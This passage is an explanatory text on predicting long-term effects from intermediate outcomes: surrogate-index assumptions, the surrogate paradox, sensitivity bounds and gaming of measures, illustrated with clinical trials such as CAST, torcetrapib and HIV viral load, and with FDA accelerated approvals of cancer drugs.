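When the relation between the intermediate and final outcomes is linear, the predicted effect is a sum of products. Athey and colleagues use the example of smaller school classes, where the intermediate outcomes are mathematics and reading scores and the final outcome is high school graduation. Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 0.3 percentage points higher. The predicted effect on graduation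 is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

The prediction is correct on average under three assumptions:

- **Unconfounded treatment.** Among people with the same X in the new experiment, who receives T is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy.** Among people in the experiment with the same S and X, Y is independent of T. This is Prentice's criterion with X added.
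- **Comparability.** People with the same S and X have the same distribution of Y in the new experiment as in the older records.

The older records must also include people like those in the experiment. If an intervention raises test scores to levels that no earlier pupil reached, the evaluator has to guess how likely pupils with such scores are to graduate.

Earlier researchers often relied on comparability without stating it. It is a strong assumption, because the relation between S and Y may depend on the place, the decade, the kind of people involved or how they came to have that value of S. Athey and colleagues prove that when T and Y never appear in the same data set, no data could contradict the assumptions taken together. They could test surrogacy and comparability on a Californian job programme only because its long-term results were already known.

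Adding intermediate outcomes makes surrogacy more plausible when they cover different routes to Y. An education programme might raise wages through mathematics, language and social skills, and an index based on mathematics alone would miss the other two. Several imperfect measures of one skill also help, although they may still leave out part of it. More measures don't necessarily solve the problem of confounders, which can make an index predict a benefit from a harmful treatment, as in Chen, Geng and Jia's example. If the older records came from untreated people in that population, 98% of those with good S and 97% of those with bad S would have good Y. The index would predict that T increases the share of people with good Y by about 0.6 percentage points, but T actually reduces it by 4.9 points.

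Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, show that a single hidden factor that affects both S and Y can violate both surrogacy and comparability. They propose correcting for it with indirect measures of the hidden factor. In a job-training programme where the factor is ability or motivation, these might be test scores from before the course and a survey of participants' confidence after it. The correction requires assumptions about how these measures relate to the other variables. It still requires that T has no side path, because no data set contains both T and Y.

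Past experiments offer another remedy. In a streaming service's ordinary records, people with more free time watch more and are also less likely to cancel, so the records exaggerate how much extra viewing reduces cancellations. Bibaut and colleagues use many earlier randomised experiments in which the company observed both outcomes. If product changes that raised viewing also tended to reduce cancellations, free time cannot be the explanation, because the company chose at random who saw each change. The method could therefore correct an exaggerated estimate of b. Their main example assumes that free time and viewing add separately to the long-term outcome, so that extra viewing has the same effect on busy and idle subscribers. This assumption would not hold in the example of Chen, Geng and Jia, where b is completely different in the two groups.

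### Conditions that rule out a reversal

An evaluator who only wants to know whether T does more good than harm needs to predict only the sign of its average effect on Y. In 2013, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele gave conditions that guarantee the right sign, even with confounders and side paths. Within every group that the confounder defines, T must never lower the chance of reaching any given level of S, higher S must never worsen average Y, and T must never worsen average Y among people with the same S. These conditions help an evaluator think about who might be an exception, but nobody can fully check them when the confounder is hidden.

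Wu and colleagues proposed conditions in 2011 that use only observable quantities. Suppose that T shifts S upwards across its whole range, so that for any threshold at least as many treated as untreated people reach it. T then cannot lower average Y if two more things are true:

- In at least one of the two arms of the trial, average Y never falls as S rises.
- At every value of S, treated people have average Y at least as good as untreated people.

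Chen, Geng and Jia's example violates the last condition because, among people with bad S, the treated do far worse than the untreated. An interim evaluator can check the shift in S directly. Checking the other conditions requires data on Y from treated people, which only a completed trial can provide.

*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) points out that researchers can check the conditions only in a completed trial, where they already know whether T improved Y, and not in the new trial, where they need them. Passing a test of the conditions in the completed trial helps only if the relation between S and Y is the same in both trials, which Hsiao and colleagues consider unlikely. A failed test is also hard to interpret, because T can improve Y even when some of the conditions are false.

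Yin and colleagues found a test that needs no data on Y from treated people. It applies when T is random, has no side path, and S and Y are each either good or bad. The evaluator needs the joint pattern of S and Y among untreated people from an earlier study, the share of treated people with bad S from the new trial, and an estimate of b. T must improve Y if b is larger than the smaller of these two numbers:

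- 2 × P(good S and good Y, untreated) + P(bad S and bad Y, untreated)
- P(bad S, treated) + P(good S and good Y, untreated)

In the example of Chen, Geng and Jia, the numbers are 0.624 and 0.372, and b is only 0.301, so the test does not rule out harm. In another invented example, the threshold is 0.486 and b is 0.575, so T must be beneficial. It raises the chance of a good Y by 0.273.

No other test could rule out the paradox in more cases using the same information. Yin and colleagues show that whenever b is below the threshold, some population would produce identical data and still have the paradox. They construct two populations that an evaluator with only this information could not tell apart. T raises the chance of good Y by 0.14 in one and lowers it by 0.10 in the other.

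However, the threshold is often very high. When Yin and colleagues used blood pressure as a surrogate for survival over ten years, b had to exceed 0.688, but their working estimate was 0.0135. Allowing for side paths makes the test harder still, because the effect of S on Y among people given T must then exceed P(good Y, untreated) + P(bad S, treated). In Chen, Geng and Jia's example that sum is 1.04, and no effect on a probability can exceed 1. For most final outcomes with many causes, the data will therefore not rule out harm, and an evaluator will need other reasons to think it unlikely.

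### How far the assumptions may fail before the sign changes

Surrogacy and comparability are rarely exactly true, so it is more practical to ask how far from true they would have to be to change the decision. Athey and colleagues derive limits on the error. If comparability holds, and treated and untreated people with the same S and X differ in average Y by at most d, the true effect lies within w × d of the index's prediction. The weight w is between 0 and 1, and an evaluator can calculate it from the new experiment. It is close to 1 when S and X barely predict who received T, and close to 0 when they predict it almost perfectly.

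If the index predicts a gain of 0.05 and w is 0.6, the true effect must be positive if d is below about 0.083. People who know the intervention can debate whether a side path or confounder could plausibly create a larger gap. Without a limit on d, and if Y has no natural maximum or minimum, the data are compatible with a true effect of any size, positive or negative.

Failures of comparability matter most when T has a large effect on S. Suppose S is either good or bad, T raises the chance of good S by 0.3, and the predicted Y for each value of S could be wrong by up to 0.05. The difference between the two predictions could then be wrong by up to 0.1, and the predicted effect of T by up to 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. If T barely changed S, the same errors would hardly matter, but the index would also predict little benefit.

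Hsiao and colleagues do something similar by simulation. They start with the relation between S and Y in each arm of one completed trial. They then generate many slightly different relations that might hold in the new trial, combine each with the new data on S, and calculate the resulting effect on Y. They call the share of these effects that are negative the "resilience probability". The name is confusing, because a high value means that the surrogate paradox is likely. If small changes in the relation produce many negative effects, the evaluator should not rely on S.

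Researchers with only one earlier trial have to assume how much the relation might change, but with several they can estimate this from how much it has varied so far, as Hsiao and Parast (2026) do in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*. As a simpler example with invented numbers, suppose that a chain predicts a gain of 0.12, and that side paths in earlier trials had an average effect of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If these effects follow a normal distribution, the chance that the side path in the next trial turns the predicted gain into a loss is less than 1%, but it rises to about 12% if the standard deviation is 0.10.

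Such probabilities are reliable only if the new trial resembles the old ones. That is a reasonable assumption for another drug of a familiar type in similar patients, but much less so for an intervention that works in a new way, since its side paths may be unlike any in the earlier trials. A handful of trials also gives a poor estimate of how much the relation varies between trials.

Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, distinguish between a marker that predicts which individuals will do well and one whose response to treatment predicts how well the treatment works. Comparing treatment effects across repeated trials can correct the common mistake of taking the first for the second. Patients with a good marker may do better in every trial even if the treatments that improve the marker most are not those that improve the outcome most.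 A decision about an intervention needs evidence that the marker is of the second kind. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) extends this comparison to surrogate indices by treating the predicted outcome as the marker.

Hughes and colleagues also recommend reporting a prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new, similar trial should fall, as well as a confidence interval for the average. With enough trials, the average can be precise even when individual results differ widely. Someone deciding about the next intervention needs to know how much they differ.

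Two other papers from 2026 propose more cautious estimates. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, address the problem that many patterns of individual benefit and harm are compatible with the same trial, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without treatment. They choose the use of S that performs best under the least favourable of these patterns. The resulting score shrinks towards zero when the data don't rule out that S is misleading, but this also weakens the prediction in cases where S was in fact reliable.

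*Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) covers a later stage, when the final outcome is known for some or all participants. Its procedure compares estimates that assume surrogacy with one that does not, and uses the assumption only where the gain in precision seems worth the possible bias. This suits a provisional decision that people will revisit as results arrive, but it requires at least some final outcomes.

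### Effects that fade

All these calculations treat S as a single measurement and Y as a single result, but both can change with time. Some companies use what *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls an "autosurrogate". They estimate the long-run effect on a measure from the short-run effect on the same measure, sometimes multiplying it by a conversion factor. This works if effects settle quickly, or if they always grow or shrink in the same proportion.

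Suppose a programme raises employment by 6 percentage points in its first year, and the effect halves every year after that. The average effect over nine years is about 1.3 points. An evaluator who treats the first year's figure as permanent overstates the benefit more than fourfold. Multiplying that figure by 0.22 would correct the error, but only for programmes whose effects fade at the same rate.

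A surrogate index can allow for some fading, because the older records show what later happened to people with a given early result. But the people in those records may have reached that result differently. Someone who found a job because of a programme may lack the skills or contacts that keep people who found the same job without help employed for years, so the early job is a worse sign of steady work. In Riverside, California, a programme that urged welfare recipients to take any job they could find had large early effects on employment and earnings, which declined over the following nine years.

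Evaluators should therefore state the date for which they want to know Y, and check whether the effect on S is growing, stable or shrinking. Two or three measurements of S over time are more informative than one, but they can't show what happens after the last measurement.

### Measures that people learn to move

A measure can also lose its meaning through gaming, which is raising the measure without improving what it is supposed to indicate. For example, teachers who drill pupils in the format of one test may raise scores without raising skills. Gaming need not be dishonest, since people who are judged by a number naturally look for ways to move it. The general principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people treat it as a target is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

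Athey and colleagues illustrate the problem with online advertisements. In older records, people who click on an informative advertisement are more likely to buy the product, because interest in it causes both the click and the purchase. Suppose that 10% of people who click buy the product, compared with 1% of those who do not. A new clickbait advertisement then raises the share of people who click by 20 percentage points but makes nobody more interested in the product. An index based on clicks predicts that purchases will rise by 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points, although they do not rise at all.

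The older relation was real, and more data of the same kind would only have made the evaluator more confident in it. It held because people clicked for one reason, and the new advertisement gave them a different reason to click. Gaming is therefore a failure of comparability that the intervention or the people running it can cause. A measure's past success in predicting the outcome gives little assurance against gaming, especially if nobody had a reason to influence the measure when researchers collected the older records.

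Several measures are harder to game than one. Clickbait may attract clicks, but visitors who are not interested will soon leave, so an index that also includes time spent on the website should be more accurate than clicks alone. People can learn to inflate that index too. A separate check that carries no reward, such as an unfamiliar test of the same skill, can show whether what the measure is meant to track has improved.

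### The conditions in brief

The conditions below support predicting the final outcome, Y, from the intermediate step, S. An evaluator who needs to know only the direction of the effect can tolerate moderate failures of these conditions if the gain through S is large enough to outweigh them.

| Condition | What must be true | What an evaluator can check before Y is known |
|---|---|---|
| Caused step | T itself improved S | The effect on S, with random assignment or a good comparison group |
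| Genuine link | Better S improves Y, and a confounder does not explain their association | Earlier studies only |
| No serious side path | T does not do more harm by other routes than good through S | Suspected side effects that appear early |
| Matching effects | T improves S in the people for whom S matters | Differences in the effect on S between known groups |
| Comparability | The relation between S and Y is the same as in the earlier data | Whether the earlier data include similar people and values of S, but not the relation itself |
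| Persistence | The effect on S lasts long enough to produce the expected Y | The trend in S up to the latest measurement |
| No gaming | S still indicates what it did in the earlier data | A separate measure that nobody has a reason to move |

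## Clinical trials that measured both the marker and the final outcome

Medicine is the best field for checking these predictions, because many randomised trials have recorded both an intermediate outcome and the final outcome in the same patients. The intermediate outcome is usually a marker, a measurement such as blood pressure or the amount of a virus in the blood. When a drug improves the marker, investigators can see whether patients also lived longer or avoided the disease.

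### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

Heart attack survivors often have premature heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Those who have many are more likely to die suddenly, and by the 1980s doctors had drugs that could suppress the beats. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of a trial registry entry, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a pilot study in 1982 that compared four drugs with placebo in 500 patients, partly to see whether any of the drugs could safely reduce premature beats for a year. The study was too small to detect an effect on deaths.

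The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then tested whether suppressing the beats saved lives. It enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour but few or no symptoms. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose beats a drug suppressed. By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients had passed this stage, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to active treatment or a placebo. This design should have favoured the drugs, since a drug had already suppressed the beats of everyone in the comparison.

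Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, more than doubled the death rate. According to the final count in NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were expected to prevent deaths from irregular heart rhythms, but 43 patients on the drugs died this way, compared with 16 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early.

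Fainting, heart failure, angina and non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. An evaluator who had confirmed that the drugs suppressed premature beats and then looked only for non-fatal harm would have seen little reason to worry.

The drugs in CAST almost certainly violated the condition that there be no serious side path. If suppressing the beats had merely been useless, the two groups would have died at the same rate. Deaths rose, so the drugs must have done harm by another route, unless suppressing the beats is itself dangerous. The investigators could not identify that route. A drug can also do harm without a side path if it makes some patients' heartbeat worse, as in Chen, Geng and Jia's example, but CAST's first stage should have screened out most such patients.

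It was also unproven that premature beats caused sudden death. A badly damaged heart might cause both, in which case removing the beats would not reduce the risk of death.

Bad trial results, like good ones, may not apply to different kinds of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors overextended CAST's findings by applying them to other conditions, such as thickened heart muscle and stable coronary disease. CAST had enrolled only high-risk survivors of heart attacks, so it provided no direct evidence about patients with these other conditions.

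### Torcetrapib

People with more HDL cholesterol in their blood tend to have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. In its main trial, ILLUMINATE, 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk received a statin, a standard cholesterol-lowering drug, either alone or with torcetrapib.

After a year, patients on torcetrapib had 72% more HDL than at the start and 25% less LDL, the cholesterol that contributes to blocked arteries. Both were large changes in the desired direction, but these patients had a 25% higher rate of major cardiovascular events than patients on the statin alone, and a 58% higher death rate (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%). The trial ended early because of these results.

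Here too, the main suspected explanation is that the drug had an effect outside the intended causal path, but this time there were early signs of one. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, by an average of 5.4 mm Hg. It also lowered potassium and raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt.

The rise in blood pressure does not explain the deaths by itself. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), 1.5% of patients whose pressure rose by 2.5 mm Hg or less died, compared with 0.9% of those whose pressure rose more. Deaths were more common among patients with larger falls in potassium, which suggests that the hormonal effect contributed. These comparisons are only suggestive, because patients were not randomly assigned to their changes in blood pressure or potassium.

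The link from HDL to the final outcome may also have failed. A sister trial found that torcetrapib did not slow the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries, the step through which higher HDL was expected to help.

### Viral load in HIV treatment

HIV destroys CD4 cells, which the immune system needs, and a patient who has lost too many of them develops AIDS. Viral load is the concentration of the virus's genetic material in the blood. By the mid-1990s, researchers had shown that adding a new drug, indinavir, to two older ones could reduce viral load to below 500 copies per millilitre in 65% to 85% of patients. They did not yet know whether those patients would stay healthier.

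Hammer, Squires and colleagues (1997), in *A Controlled Trial of Two Nucleoside Analogues plus Indinavir*, tested indinavir in 1,156 patients with low CD4 counts who had already taken one of the older drugs. All the patients took two older drugs, and the investigators randomly assigned half to add indinavir and half to add a placebo. They later measured viral load in stored blood from 190 randomly chosen patients.

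After four weeks, viral load, the marker, had typically fallen about 60-fold with three drugs and 8-fold with two. At 24 weeks, 60% of the three-drug group had fewer than 500 copies per millilitre, compared with 9% of the two-drug group. CD4 counts also rose much more with three drugs.

The final outcome improved along with the markers. Of the 577 patients on three drugs, 33 (6%) developed AIDS or died, compared with 63 of the 579 (11%) on two. Eight patients died on three drugs and 18 on two. After a median follow-up of 38 weeks, the trial's monitoring board recommended closing it because the difference between the groups had passed a limit set in advance.

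Hammer and colleagues point out that early stopping tends to exaggerate a benefit, because a trial is more likely to reach its stopping limit when chance has widened the gap between groups. But more patients gave up the two-drug treatment (28%, against 12% for three drugs), some of them to get drugs like indinavir elsewhere, and this would have narrowed the gap.

Indinavir also had a harmful effect that did not act through the marker. Kidney stones or the pain they cause affected 21 patients in the three-drug group and 5 in the other group. But severe symptoms of all kinds were only slightly more common with three drugs (21% versus 18%), so the harm was small compared with the halving of AIDS and death.

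Other HIV trials also support viral load as a marker, though less strongly. In 16 randomised trials of older drugs, with 13,045 participants, patients whose viral load had fallen tenfold by 24 weeks had about half the risk of AIDS or death. Treatments that reduced viral load more also tended to delay the disease more. But when two treatments differed by a given amount on the markers, the difference in AIDS and death could vary.

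The relation between viral load and clinical outcome also seems to hold across drugs. EuroSIDA (2005), a European study of people with HIV, found that patients with the same viral load had similar rates of AIDS or death whichever drugs they took, although they had not received their drugs at random.

Viral load is probably such a good marker because the virus causes the disease and the drugs work by stopping it from multiplying. Premature heartbeats and low HDL may only be signs of other problems. Canada's Common Drug Review, which advised public drug plans, accepted viral load in every HIV submission it considered, according to *Surrogate outcomes*. The Review was more sceptical about a standard measure of blood sugar, which it rejected for two of three oral drugs for type 2 diabetes.

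### Blood pressure in people with and without diabetes

High blood pressure is a major cause of strokes and heart disease, and US guidelines once advised doctors to bring systolic pressure below 130 mm Hg in people with diabetes. The ACCORD trial tested a lower target. As Yin and colleagues describe, investigators at 77 clinical sites randomly assigned 4,733 people with type 2 diabetes to a target below 120 or below 140, and followed them for 4.7 years on average. After one year, systolic pressure averaged 119.3 in the first group and 133.5 in the second, so the intermediate step, lower blood pressure, had clearly occurred.

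The effect on the final outcome was less clear. The combined rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths was 1.87% a year with the lower target and 2.09% with the higher one, a reduction of 12% with a confidence interval from a 27% reduction to a 6% increase. Overall deaths were slightly more common with the lower target, though the difference was well within chance. However, strokes were 41% less common with the lower target.

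The SPRINT trial, published in 2015, used the same two targets in 9,361 people who had a high cardiovascular risk but no diabetes. After a year, average pressure was 121.4 mm Hg in the lower-target group and 136.2 mm Hg in the other, almost the same gap as in ACCORD. The lower target reduced cardiovascular events by 25% and deaths by 27%, and the investigators stopped the treatment early.

SPRINT and ACCORD are weak evidence for a failure of comparability in which very low blood pressure protects people without diabetes but does little for people with it. SPRINT's confidence interval ran from an 11% to a 36% reduction, which overlaps heavily with ACCORD's. If the true effects were identical, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five. ACCORD was also the smaller trial, and its participants had far fewer cardiovascular events than the planners had expected. Unlike ACCORD,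 SPRINT counted heart failure in its main outcome.

BPROAD, published in 2024, makes chance the more likely explanation for ACCORD's result. It compared the same blood pressure targets in 12,821 Chinese people with type 2 diabetes and found that the lower target reduced cardiovascular events by 21%. ACCORD's 2010 result was therefore not proof that blood pressure fails as a marker in people with diabetes.

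The same fall in blood pressure does not predict the same benefit for every population and outcome. In ACCORD, it had a much larger estimated effect on strokes than on cardiovascular events overall. Yin and colleagues cite research showing that diabetes doubles or triples cardiovascular risk at every level of systolic pressure. Suppose treatment cuts everyone's risk by a fifth. It would lower a 1% annual risk by 0.2 percentage points and a 3% annual risk by 0.6, so a prediction based on people without diabetes would underestimate the absolute benefit in people with diabetes.

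### How researchers validate a marker across trials

One trial shows whether a marker predicted the result of one treatment. To find out whether it can predict others, researchers combine many trials. Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues (2025), in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, describe three levels of evidence for a marker:

- It is biologically plausible that the marker lies on the path to the final outcome.
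- Patients with better values of the marker have better final outcomes.
- In randomised trials, treatments with larger effects on the marker have larger effects on the final outcome.

A marker can predict which patients will do well without predicting which treatments work. Torcetrapib raised average HDL but caused more major cardiovascular events. Yet among patients who took the drug, those with larger rises in HDL had fewer events, as Daniel Rader pointed out in an article on the trial. Those patients may have been healthier from the start or taken their pills more regularly.

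Hughes and colleagues trace the usual pair of measures to work by Buyse and colleagues in 2000. An individual-level R-squared describes how closely the marker and the final outcome go together among patients. A trial-level R-squared compares treatment effects, with each trial supplying one point. If aᵢ is the effect on the marker in trial i, and yᵢ the effect on the final outcome, researchers fit the line

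yᵢ = k + m × aᵢ + eᵢ

where k and m are constants and eᵢ is the part of the effect that the line fails to predict. Then

trial-level R-squared = 1 − variance of e ÷ variance of y

An R-squared of 1 means the effect on the marker predicts the effect on the final outcome exactly, and 0 means it doesn't help predict it at all. Germany's drug assessment institute, IQWiG, regards a correlation of at least 0.85 as high, which is an R-squared of about 0.72. Even at that level, the typical prediction error is about 53% of what it would be if researchers ignored the marker and always predicted the average effect.

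Even when R-squared is high, a treatment can improve the marker and worsen the final outcome. Suppose the treatments in four trials improve a marker by 1, 2, 3 and 4 units and change survival by −1, 0, 1 and 2 percentage points. The points lie exactly on a line, so R-squared is 1, but the treatment that improves the marker least reduces survival. Researchers therefore also calculate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the marker that would predict a statistically significant effect on the final outcome.

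The rate at which the kidneys lose their ability to filter blood is an unusually good marker by these tests. Kidney failure may take 10 to 20 years to develop, which is too long for most trials. Across 66 randomised trials, a treatment's effect on this rate over three years predicted its effect on later kidney outcomes, with a trial-level R-squared of 0.97 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.00). Slowing the loss by 0.75 units a year was associated with a 23% lower risk of those outcomes, and treatments that did not slow it had little predicted benefit.

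The biology is equally convincing, because nobody reaches kidney failure without losing filtering capacity. However, the marker and the later outcome agree partly because of how the outcome was defined. Besides dialysis and transplants, it usually included a large fall in filtering capacity or a doubling of creatinine, a substance in the blood that doctors use to estimate that capacity. Measurements taken too early can also mislead, because many treatments cause an immediate change in filtering that differs from their long-term effect.

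Trials validate a marker only for the kinds of treatment and patient they studied. Taylor and colleagues note that LDL cholesterol is a valid surrogate for cardiovascular death with statins but seems to predict it less well with fibrates, another class of drugs. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* (2020), a statistical guide for doctors, explains that validation is limited in this way because a disease can lead to the final outcome by several paths and a treatment can act in several ways.

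Even a serious event can be a poor surrogate for death. *Assessment of Nonfatal Myocardial Infarction as a Surrogate* (O'Fee, Deych and colleagues, 2021) combined 144 trials with 1.2 million patients and found that treatments that prevent non-fatal heart attacks do not necessarily save lives. Preventing a heart attack is still worthwhile in itself, but this finding is a reason to measure deaths separately.

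Some researchers doubt that trial-level correlations can show whether a marker is a reliable substitute for the final outcome. Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026), in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, simulated trials of cancer screening in which the marker was the number of cancers diagnosed at an advanced stage. The correlation between screening's effect on that number and its effect on deaths was only 0.61 when screening saved lives entirely by reducing advanced-stage diagnoses, and still 0.41 when it reduced them but saved no lives.

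Several things could obscure the difference. Cancer deaths are rare in such trials, so each estimate of the effect on deaths varies a lot by chance, and early detection helps much more with some cancers than with others. Chance can also create a correlation, because a group that happens to include more people with cancer will tend to have both more advanced cases and more deaths.

Sasieni and colleagues also imagine a set of trials in which higher attendance at screening goes with fewer deaths. A new programme might then achieve excellent attendance but leave people with positive results waiting so long for a diagnosis that few benefit. The correlation in the earlier trials would be real, but it would not predict the new programme's effect on deaths, because a later step had failed. They recommend causal reasoning and separate studies of what might go wrong, because once there are enough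 trials to calculate a reliable correlation, there are also enough to measure the effect on deaths directly. This objection is strongest for new kinds of screening, where trials are few and expensive.

### How many accepted markers have this support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a table of markers that drug companies may use in place of final outcomes. For *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), a team led by the epidemiologist Joshua Wallach searched for meta-analyses (which combine the results of several trials) on 37 of these markers, covering 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. The team found none for 22 of the markers.

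The 54 meta-analyses of the other 15 markers covered 109 pairs of a marker and a clinical outcome. They reported a correlation or an R-squared for 59 pairs, only 10 of which had a result that reached IQWiG's threshold. For the remaining 50 pairs, they reported only other statistics, and about half of these pairs had at least one statistically significant result.

The lack of a meta-analysis does not show that a marker is bad. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* reports that FDA officials say they also consider biological evidence, epidemiological studies and the agency's own analyses of trial data. Outsiders cannot judge that evidence from the table alone. Jordan (2024), in *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints*, reports that Wallach wants the agency to add a summary of the evidence for each marker, or to make clear when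 no studies exist.

Cancer markers vary just as widely. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) reviews 39 evaluations of 12 markers for survival in colorectal cancer. The table below shows the median trial-level R-squared for three of these markers, with the kidney marker for comparison. The last column gives the typical prediction error as a share of the error from ignoring the marker.

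| Marker | Final outcome | Trial-level R-squared | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of loss of kidney filtering | Kidney failure and related outcomes | 0.97 | 17% |
| Survival without the cancer returning (stage II or III colon cancer) | Survival | 0.92 | 28% |
| Survival without the cancer getting worse (cancer that has spread) | Survival | 0.55 | 67% |
| Share of patients whose tumours shrink (cancer that has spread) | Survival | 0.33 | 82% |

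Knowing how much a treatment shrinks tumours reduces the error in predicting its effect on survival by less than a fifth. Shrinkage can still show that a drug acts on the cancer, which is useful evidence about an early causal step.

The bodies that decide which drugs to pay for often see little validation of surrogates either. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examines 18 cancer appraisals by NICE, which advises England's health service. Of the 37 surrogates discussed in the appraisals, 11 had evidence from randomised trials, 7 had observational evidence, 12 relied on clinical opinion, and 7 had no supporting evidence.

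### Famous failures and missing trials

CAST and torcetrapib are famous because their results were shocking. They show that a drug can improve a marker and kill patients, but not how often this happens. When a marker and the final outcome agree, as they did for indinavir, the story is less striking and less likely to be retold. Retelling can also exaggerate a failure. Yin and colleagues repeat a claim that flecainide killed more than 50,000 people, which requires extrapolating far beyond the 1,498 patients in CAST's comparison of the two drugs.

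Companies seldom pay for a trial with thousands of patients unless a drug has already improved a marker, so the record contains many drugs that improved a marker and few that didn't but might have helped patients anyway. Once doctors trust a marker, researchers also have less reason to keep measuring the final outcome, and they could take years to notice that a later drug causes harm through another path. The missing trials may make trusted markers look better than they are, which is the opposite of the bias that famous failures create.

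Trials that stop early also leave the long-term effect uncertain. Hammer and colleagues could not say how long the benefit of indinavir would last, because most of their patients had taken it for less than a year. To estimate more fairly how often markers fail to predict the final outcome, researchers would need to follow every drug that regulators approved based on a marker until that outcome was known.

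## Drug approvals granted on intermediate evidence

Since 1992, the FDA has used accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions and meet an unmet need. It may approve such a drug early because the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients benefit. Depending on the result, the FDA can convert the approval to a regular one or withdraw it.

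Each approval covers an indication, a particular use of a drug, such as treating stomach cancer after two other treatments have failed. A drug can succeed in one indication and fail in another.

Early evidence for a cancer drug often comes from a trial with no control group, in which every patient takes the drug and investigators record how many tumours shrink. Tumours rarely shrink by themselves, so the drug almost certainly caused any shrinkage. But such a trial can't show whether the drug lengthened patients' lives, because some patients with advanced cancer live much longer than others on any treatment.

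### What became of 46 cancer approvals

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) used public FDA data to trace the 129 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2023. Of the 46 approved from 2013 to 2017, all more than five years earlier, 20 (43%) had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, meaning longer survival or better quality of life. The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 (63%) to regular approval, 10 (22%) had been withdrawn, and 7 (15%) were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.

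The FDA must therefore have converted at least nine of these indications without a demonstrated gain in survival or quality of life. Liu and colleagues also looked at the evidence the FDA had relied on for the 48 conversions from the whole period.

| Evidence for conversion | Indications |
|---|---|
| Longer survival | 19 (40%) |
| Longer time before the cancer grew or the patient died | 21 (44%) |
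| Tumour shrinkage and how long it lasted | 5 (10%) |
| Tumour shrinkage alone | 2 (4%) |
| None, since the confirmatory trial was negative | 1 (2%) |

In 28 of the 48 cases, the confirming evidence was a surrogate. Such evidence is weaker than it sounds, because doctors usually judge both shrinkage and growth from scans of the same tumours. A drug that slows tumours without prolonging life can pass both tests. In colorectal cancer that has spread, for example, a treatment's effect on tumour growth only roughly predicts its effect on survival.

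The regular approval also often covered different patients, with an indication that differed from the provisional one in 30 of the 48 cases. According to *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), a press release from the American Association for Cancer Research, the new indication was usually broader and often covered an earlier stage of treatment. A trial in patients who have had little treatment can show that a drug works in them, but applying the result to patients who have run out of other options assumes that the two groups are comparable.

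### Why an undemonstrated benefit may still exist

Some of the drugs in the other 57% of these approvals may also work. Seven of the 26 indications without a demonstrated benefit still had trials in progress. Excluding those seven, 20 of 39 indications (51%) had a demonstrated benefit. Depending on the results of the remaining trials, the share for the whole group could be between 43% and 59%.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2022. The median time to full approval was 2.15 years when a confirmatory trial had shown longer survival and 3.70 years when it had not. Good results tend to arrive early, so an indication that is still unresolved after five years is probably less likely to gain full approval than one that has just received accelerated approval.

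Some of the remaining drugs may prolong life even though no trial has shown it. A trial that measures how soon tumours grow can be too small or too short to detect a difference in survival, and patients in its control group may take the drug later, which narrows any difference. Even a clearly negative result often means only that the drug was no better than standard treatment, and it may be just as good.

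The 43% could also be too high, because a statistically significant gain may be too small to matter to patients. And it doesn't measure the success rate of surrogates in general, since the FDA had already rejected drugs with less promising results.

The value of early approval depends on what patients gain from the good drugs and lose from the bad ones, so a high failure rate would not by itself make it a bad policy. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* names several drugs that reached patients early this way and are now essential, including pembrolizumab for melanoma and lung cancer.

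### Later counts, and the patients who took withdrawn drugs

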